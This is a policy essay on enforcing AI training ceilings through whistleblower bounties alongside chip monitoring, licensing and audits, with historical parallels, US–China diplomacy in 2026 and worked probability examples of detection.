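People have proposed using citizens to police arms treaties before. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the wartime atomic bomb project and later won the Nobel Peace Prize, promoted "societal verification" in the 1990s. He wanted countries that gave up nuclear weapons to pass laws giving citizens the right and the duty to report violations to an international body. This is difficult because the government breaking the treaty would also have to protect the person who reports it.

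Mordechai Vanunu's case shows how severely a state can punish a whistleblower. Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear complex near Dimona, gave photographs and details of its weapons work to the Sunday Times in 1986. Before the newspaper published them, an Israeli agent lured him from London to Rome, where other agents abducted him and took him to Israel. A court convicted him of treason and espionage in a closed trial. He spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement, and after his release in 2004 Israel restricted his travel and contact with foreigners.

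Israel had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Vanunu did not expose a breach of it, and Israel kept its weapons. His case is a better guide to what a state may do to an informant than to whether informants can enforce a treaty. It also shows that an informant who reaches a friendly country may still be unsafe without protection there.

Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet biologist who defected to Britain in 1989, is a closer parallel. He exposed a secret programme that broke the Biological Weapons Convention. Britain took him in, so he avoided Vanunu's fate, but Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992.

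By the time Pasechnik defected, the convention had been in force for 14 years, and the programme had employed tens of thousands of people. This counts against the argument that large projects leak. If 1,000 of those people knew enough to expose the programme and decided independently, it would have had an even chance of staying secret for 14 years only if each person's chance of reporting it was about 0.005% a year, compared with the 1% and 3% in Quinn's examples. The figure of 1,000 is a guess, and a modern engineer can send a file abroad far more easily than a Soviet scientist could, but fear and isolation can evidently keep a very large project secret.

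Nuclear inspectors have relied heavily on governments to learn about hidden work. Scher and his colleagues note that intelligence from member states helped the International Atomic Energy Agency investigate undeclared activities in Iran and North Korea. The agency's system also encourages internal reporting, but nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects informants from their own governments.

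### What an international scheme would need

The office that receives tips should be separate from any government that might be breaking the limits. It could keep informants' names and original documents to itself, and give inspectors only a location and a description of what to look for. That would require changing the proposed rule that the United States and China receive everything.

The office would then have to check a tip without revealing that it had one. It could hide the visit among others, but this works less well once inspectors find a breach. Suppose a country has 200 declared sites and inspectors visit ten a year, supposedly at random. A random choice would include the site in breach only 5% of the time. If the government had put the chance of a tip at 50%, a successful inspection should raise its estimate to about 95%, and it would start looking for the informant. Visiting every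 site each year would protect the informant much better, because inspectors might have found the breach without a tip.

An undeclared site is harder to inspect because inspectors would have no routine reason to go there. They would have to wait for satellite images or purchase records that justified a visit, and the training run might finish first.

An informant and her family also need a way to leave the country, preferably before the inspection. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution, but Scher and his colleagues think it may need an amendment or a supplement to ensure that AI whistleblowers qualify. The United States has made special arrangements before, with a 1949 law that allowed up to 100 defectors a year to settle there with their immediate families and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and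 the Baltic states. For an AI scheme, a third country might be a better refuge, because Beijing would probably see American asylum as a reward for spying, and Washington would see Chinese asylum the same way.

The reward must come from money that no suspected country can withhold. Under the proposed agreement, members of the Executive Council fund the budget, so at first the United States and China could each threaten to cut off payments. Countries could instead pay into a trust in advance and let independent trustees decide on awards. A $200 million trust could pay about fifteen rewards of $12.7 million, the amount the senior researcher in the earlier example needed to break even. That amount covers her lost earnings and shares, but not exile or the risk of prison.

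### Are bounties easier to agree on than a treaty?

Quinn thinks enforcement can reach across borders. In Extinction Bounties' *Making It Global*, he says fine-insured bounties should be an "easier sell" than other proposed international treaties. Ideally, countries would agree on a list of forbidden AI activities. If they could not, a group such as the United States, the EU, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia could pass coordinated laws. Failing that, the United States could act alone. It would apply its limit to anyone who operates there or does business with its citizens, and pay whoever reported a violator anywhere in the world.

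He compares this last option to American laws on foreign bribery and sanctions, which already apply to conduct abroad. He considers armed conflict over it very unlikely, because the rule would affect only a few thousand leading researchers, many of whom are themselves worried about the technology.

A country could adopt bounties through an ordinary domestic law, without foreign inspectors in its data centres or a shared register of chips. Allies that already exchange evidence and extradite suspects might agree fairly quickly.

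China would have little reason to view an American bounty more kindly than the United States would view a Chinese one. If China banned training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and offered $10 million for the job logs of an American run, the US government would almost certainly treat an engineer who accepted as a thief of trade secrets working for a foreign power. The legal immunity for confidential reports to American officials would not help her.

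Suspicion between the US and China was already high in late 2026. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia in November over his relationship with a businesswoman whom American security services reportedly suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

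Governments could remove much of the legal risk by agreeing in advance that informants may report listed breaches to an international office and accept payment for doing so. But each government would then be allowing the office to buy its secrets, and that may be as hard to negotiate as inspections. Quinn's claim is therefore plausible for a coalition of allies but much less plausible for the two countries that matter most.

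### Where the US–China dialogue stands

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI risks, but not about a limit on development. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ mainly in that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI.

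On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that each government would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. OpenAI took four weeks to notify Australia after documenting the Medicare breach, so warnings sent over a hotline between governments could still arrive late. A hotline would also do little to expose a forbidden training run, because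 a run that goes to plan is not an incident, and a government that had approved the run would not report it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to always keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. It is unclear whether officials held the separate exchange promised for November.

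Trump's position is unclear. He said that he and Xi both want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". An agreement that allowed foreign inspectors into American data centres would seem to count as that. The two presidents expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

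## Why combine bounties with monitoring and licensing?

An authority can combine monitoring, licensing, audits and bounties within its own borders, mainly because they produce different kinds of evidence. Monitoring shows where chips are and how heavily they are used. Licences and audits show what a developer has declared and whether its records match. An informant can explain what the developer intended, and may be the only source on research that needs few chips.

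| Breach | Instrument most likely to catch it | Useful second source |
|---|---|---|
| Training at a large undeclared data centre | Chip register, supplier records and satellite images | Builders and technicians |
| A forbidden run on rented chips | The cloud company's billing records | The developer's staff |
| An unlicensed run at a known site | Power readings compared with the list of licences | Technicians |
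| One long run declared as several legal ones | An employee who can read the job logs | An inspector who repeats part of the training |
| An accidental excess over the ceiling | An audit that adds up the operations | The developer's own report |
| Forbidden research on a few chips | A researcher on the project | Interviews with staff |
| Internal use of a forbidden model | An employee who works with it | An audit of usage records |

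These matches are judgments, since nobody has yet enforced a training ceiling.

The instruments also make one another harder to evade. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and his colleagues identify six largely independent ways to check a rule, three based on hardware and three on people. A developer that wants to defeat the security features in its chips needs people to find a flaw, tamper with the chips or alter their design at the factory. A hardware specialist told the researchers that many employees would normally know about a changed chip design, because it needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail. Any of those employees could report it, so a reward for informants makes the hardware checks more reliable.

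Declarations can help informants in turn. Baker and his colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially read some of what their employer has told inspectors. In the earlier example, a developer declares eleven legal runs but trains one illegal model. An engineer who knows only that her project has lasted four months may not realise that anything is wrong. Reading the declaration could alert her, because it would list eleven models she had never heard of.

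### Hypothetical example: three chances to catch a breach

Suppose monitoring has a 30% chance of both noticing and proving a breach, audits have a 20% chance, and tips have a 40% chance. If the three succeed or fail independently, the chance that they all fail is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 34%, so at least one succeeds about 66% of the time.

The developer that would gain $500 million from a breach and be fined $1.2 billion if caught is deterred only if the probability of detection is above about 42%. None of the three instruments reaches that level alone, but any two together do. Monitoring and audits detect 44% of breaches, audits and tips 52%, and monitoring and tips 58%.

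The 66% figure is too high if the instruments tend to miss the same breaches. Audits and some hardware checks rely on the same job logs, so a developer that falsifies the logs may defeat both. If only a few loyal managers work on the project, a tip is less likely and the logs are easier to falsify. The next table assumes that half of all breaches are careless and half are well hidden.

| | Monitoring | Audits | Tips | At least one of them |
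|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless breach | 50% | 35% | 70% | 90% |
| Well-hidden breach | 10% | 5% | 10% | 23% |
| Average | 30% | 20% | 40% | 57% |

Each instrument's average chance of catching a breach is the same as before, but the combined chance has fallen from 66% to 57%. In the worst case, monitoring and audits would catch only breaches that a tip would have exposed anyway, so the combined chance would be 40%.

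A developer can choose how to commit its breach, and one that can hide it well faces only a 23% chance of being caught. Its expected fine is then about $277 million, far less than the gain, so the fine would not deter it even though the average chance of 57% looks high enough. To deter that developer, an authority needs evidence that the developer does not control, such as a cloud company's bills or readings from separate sensors. A second audit of the same logs would add much less.

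### Hypothetical example: an alarm and a tip

An authority also has to decide how far to trust a warning. Suppose it monitors 200 sites, 2 of which are in breach, and its alarm flags 90% of the sites in breach and 5% of the lawful ones. On average, it flags 1.8 sites in breach and 9.9 lawful ones, so only about 15% of flagged sites are in breach. The share is this low, even with a fairly accurate alarm, because lawful sites outnumber those in breach by 99 to 1.

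Software for detecting AI-written essays has the same problem. In an example from *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of such software, a positive result means only about a 16% chance that AI wrote the essay.

Now suppose somebody sends a tip about one of the flagged sites, and such tips are ten times as likely at a site in breach as at a lawful one. If errors in the tip and the alarm are independent, the odds of a breach rise from 1.8 : 9.9 to 18 : 9.9, a probability of about 65%. Without the alarm, the tip would have raised the probability to only about 9%.

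However, the two warnings may have the same cause. A technician might report that ten thousand chips have been busy for four months, but the power used by those chips also set off the alarm. If this overlap made the tip only twice as likely at a guilty flagged site as at a lawful one, the probability of guilt would be about 27%. Investigators should ask informants what they saw, partly to learn whether it adds anything to the sensor readings.

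The first example counted a breach as caught if any one instrument detected it, while here the authority gains confidence by waiting for two warnings. It can't get the full benefit of both approaches. If the authority receives tips on 40% of guilty sites and 4% of lawful ones, investigating only sites with both an alarm and a tip would cover 36% of the guilty sites and almost no lawful ones. Investigating after either warning would cover 94% of the guilty sites and about 17 lawful ones.

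A reasonable compromise is to demand job logs after either an alarm or a tip, and to reserve more intrusive checks, such as repeating part of a training run, for sites with both. That would mean about 19 demands for logs, which a small staff could handle. A very low ceiling would make this much harder. With 20,000 sites to watch and only two in breach, the alarm would flag about 1,000 lawful sites, and fewer than 2% of sites with both an alarm and a tip would be in breach.

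### What a bounty depends on

Beri and Baker call whistleblower programmes a possible "force multiplier" for AI regulation because they would help expose breaches of many different rules. Those rules must first exist in writing, and no American law yet sets a ceiling on training.

The authority also needs records to prove what an informant reports. Suppose insiders report half of all breaches, and the authority can use job logs to prove 80% of those. Tips would then catch 40% of breaches, as in the first example. If developers could lawfully delete their logs, and the authority then proved only 20% of the reported breaches, tips would catch 10%. The three instruments together would catch about 50% instead of 66%. Audit rules could require developers to keep logs, which might help a bounty scheme more than a larger bounty would.

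A court or agency with expert staff has to judge each bounty claim, and somebody has to be able to pay. Licensing could help with payment, because the authority could refuse to license a large training run until the developer had deposited money or bought insurance to cover the fine. But a developer that never applied for a licence would have done neither, so the state would still need to guarantee the reward.

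### Can informants replace regulation?

Poppy Alexander, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, argues in Bloomberg Tax's *AI Whistleblowers Can’t Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* (2025) that American lawmakers are protecting informants instead of regulating AI. She supports protection and testified for a Colorado bill that would have provided it, but she also wants clear rules. She objects to leaving individual employees as the only check on an industry that had already attracted more than $100 billion in investment.

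In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Sonia Katyal is more willing to start without new regulation. She argues that because legislators are reluctant to act on discrimination by algorithms, we should look for remedies within private industry, including whistleblower protection. This makes sense for discrimination, which existing civil rights laws often forbid, but an employee can't report a breach of a training ceiling until a legislature passes one.

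Whistleblower laws have a strong record in fraud cases. Luskin (2025), in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, reports that tips accounted for about 70% of the money the United States recovered in civil fraud cases from 1987 to 2023, or nearly $53 billion. The government might have found some of those frauds anyway, but the figure is too large to dismiss. Fraud enforcement also had detailed laws, experienced prosecutors and many defendants who could pay, so the figure supports Alexander's case for combining bounties with monitoring and licensing.

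Beri and Baker worry that companies might cite generous rewards as a reason to resist audits. This is a prediction about politics, and the harm from such a bargain would depend on which safeguards it removed. Suppose larger rewards raised the chance of catching a breach through tips from 40% to 50%, but the legislature gave up audits in return. Monitoring and tips would together catch 65% of breaches, almost the same as the original 66%. That calculation understates the harm, because auditors can also check that a developer keeps complete logs, and many tips would be impossible to prove without those logs. If developers also escaped monitoring, the total would fall to 50%.

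### When paid tips drain inspection

New York City's rewards for reporting idling vehicles have both replaced public inspection and drained its resources. Streetsblog NYC's *Council bill could chill citizen reporting that dramatically boosted idling enforcement* (2024) describes the city's earlier enforcement as negligible and predicts more than 100,000 violations that year thanks to citizens' reports. Citizens receive 25% of the fine when the city brings the case and 50% when they bring it themselves. According to WDEF's *NYC Citizens Earn Nearly $1M Each Reporting Idling Vehicles, Prompting Reform Efforts*, 95% of complaints are substantiated, and one person has earned $895,737.

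Complaints rose from 49,000 in 2022 to 124,000 in 2024. The city's environment commissioner, Rohit Aggarwala, testified that air inspectors were spending most of their time processing complaints, according to citymeetings.nyc's *CACP's failure to improve air quality in environmental justice communities* (2024). Most complaints came from wealthier areas, so enforcement shifted away from neighbourhoods the city had meant to prioritise. By March 2025, Aggarwala's department considered the workload close to unsustainable and said it was displacing work on noise and dust, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Challenges with citizen air complaint program and its impact on DEP resources* (2025). The department wanted the law changed, so it had reason to stress the burden, but the growth in complaints makes its account believable. A bill to adjust the rewards and set deadlines for complaints, described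 in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 561* (2026), is still in committee.

The city had done little inspection for idling, so the reports could not displace much of it. Checking a report of forbidden training would take far more work than checking a video of a truck, and the work would require scarce experts. If an AI office with 20 inspectors received 2,000 tips a year and spent ten hours on each, tips would occupy about 11 of them full time. The office would need separate staff and funding for tips. It could not count on fines for that funding, because years might pass without one.

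American chip controls may soon face this problem. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the export-control bureau, told Congress in July 2026 that its investigators already had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. The President has asked for 370 more staff and $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million. If the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act passed without that money, the bureau would probably neglect other cases to meet the bill's 60-day deadline for opening investigations.

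The best statistical evidence on how private enforcement affects public enforcement comes from environmental law. In *Private citizen suits and public enforcement*, Langpap and Shimshack (2010) used a method designed to separate cause from coincidence and found that citizens' lawsuits led American regulators to monitor more but impose significantly fewer sanctions. That may do little harm if a private lawsuit produces a similar fine. It could do more harm under a hard limit on AI development, because a bounty hunter who wins a fine has no power to stop the training or withdraw a licence. The law should therefore require the authority to consider stopping the training and withdrawing the licence whenever a private claim succeeds.

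### A modest design or a full one?

In the modest design, an agency investigates tips and pays informants a share of the penalty. A full fine-insured bounty adds private hunters and insurance.

| | Agency pays a share of the penalty | Full fine-insured bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Public staff, with rewards from fines or a public fund | Premiums, private investigations and a tribunal |
| Time to set up | Possibly under a year once a limit exists | Unknown, since nobody has built one |
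| Time to decide a claim | As long as the agency takes | Potentially shorter, because hunters can go straight to court |
| Legal change | A reward programme and protection for informants | Also private prosecution, access to evidence and rules for insurers |

Both designs cost money. A hypothetical agency office with 30 staff, at $250,000 each per year, would cost $37.5 million over five years. Two competing firms like the one in the earlier example, at $10 million a year each, would cost $100 million over the same period. Taxpayers would not pay the firms directly. But if there were one $10 million bounty every five years, the firms would close, and the full design would depend on tips from employees, as the modest one does.

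The modest design could start much sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as feasible in under a year, and AI systems that could check confidential data and release only the result as feasible in one to four years. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would give the export-control bureau 120 days to open a secure website for tips, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

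Paying informants can take far longer. People who report tax evasion to the Internal Revenue Service wait an average of 11 years for their rewards, according to Mondaq's *IRS Whistleblower Program Reform*, and the delays have discouraged others from reporting. With an 11-year wait and a 5% discount rate, the senior researcher in the earlier example would need a reward of about $22 million instead of $12.7 million. A bill that a House committee has approved would add interest if the agency took more than 12 months to pay after collecting the money, but it wouldn't compensate informants for the years before collection. An AI scheme could pay part of the reward from public money as soon as a tribunal confirmed the breach, and the rest after collecting the fine.

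The full design's clearest advantage is that informants don't depend on a slow or unwilling agency. Adding the right to sue after sixty days would give the modest design much of that advantage. It would also require much less new law than compulsory insurance and a market for evidence.
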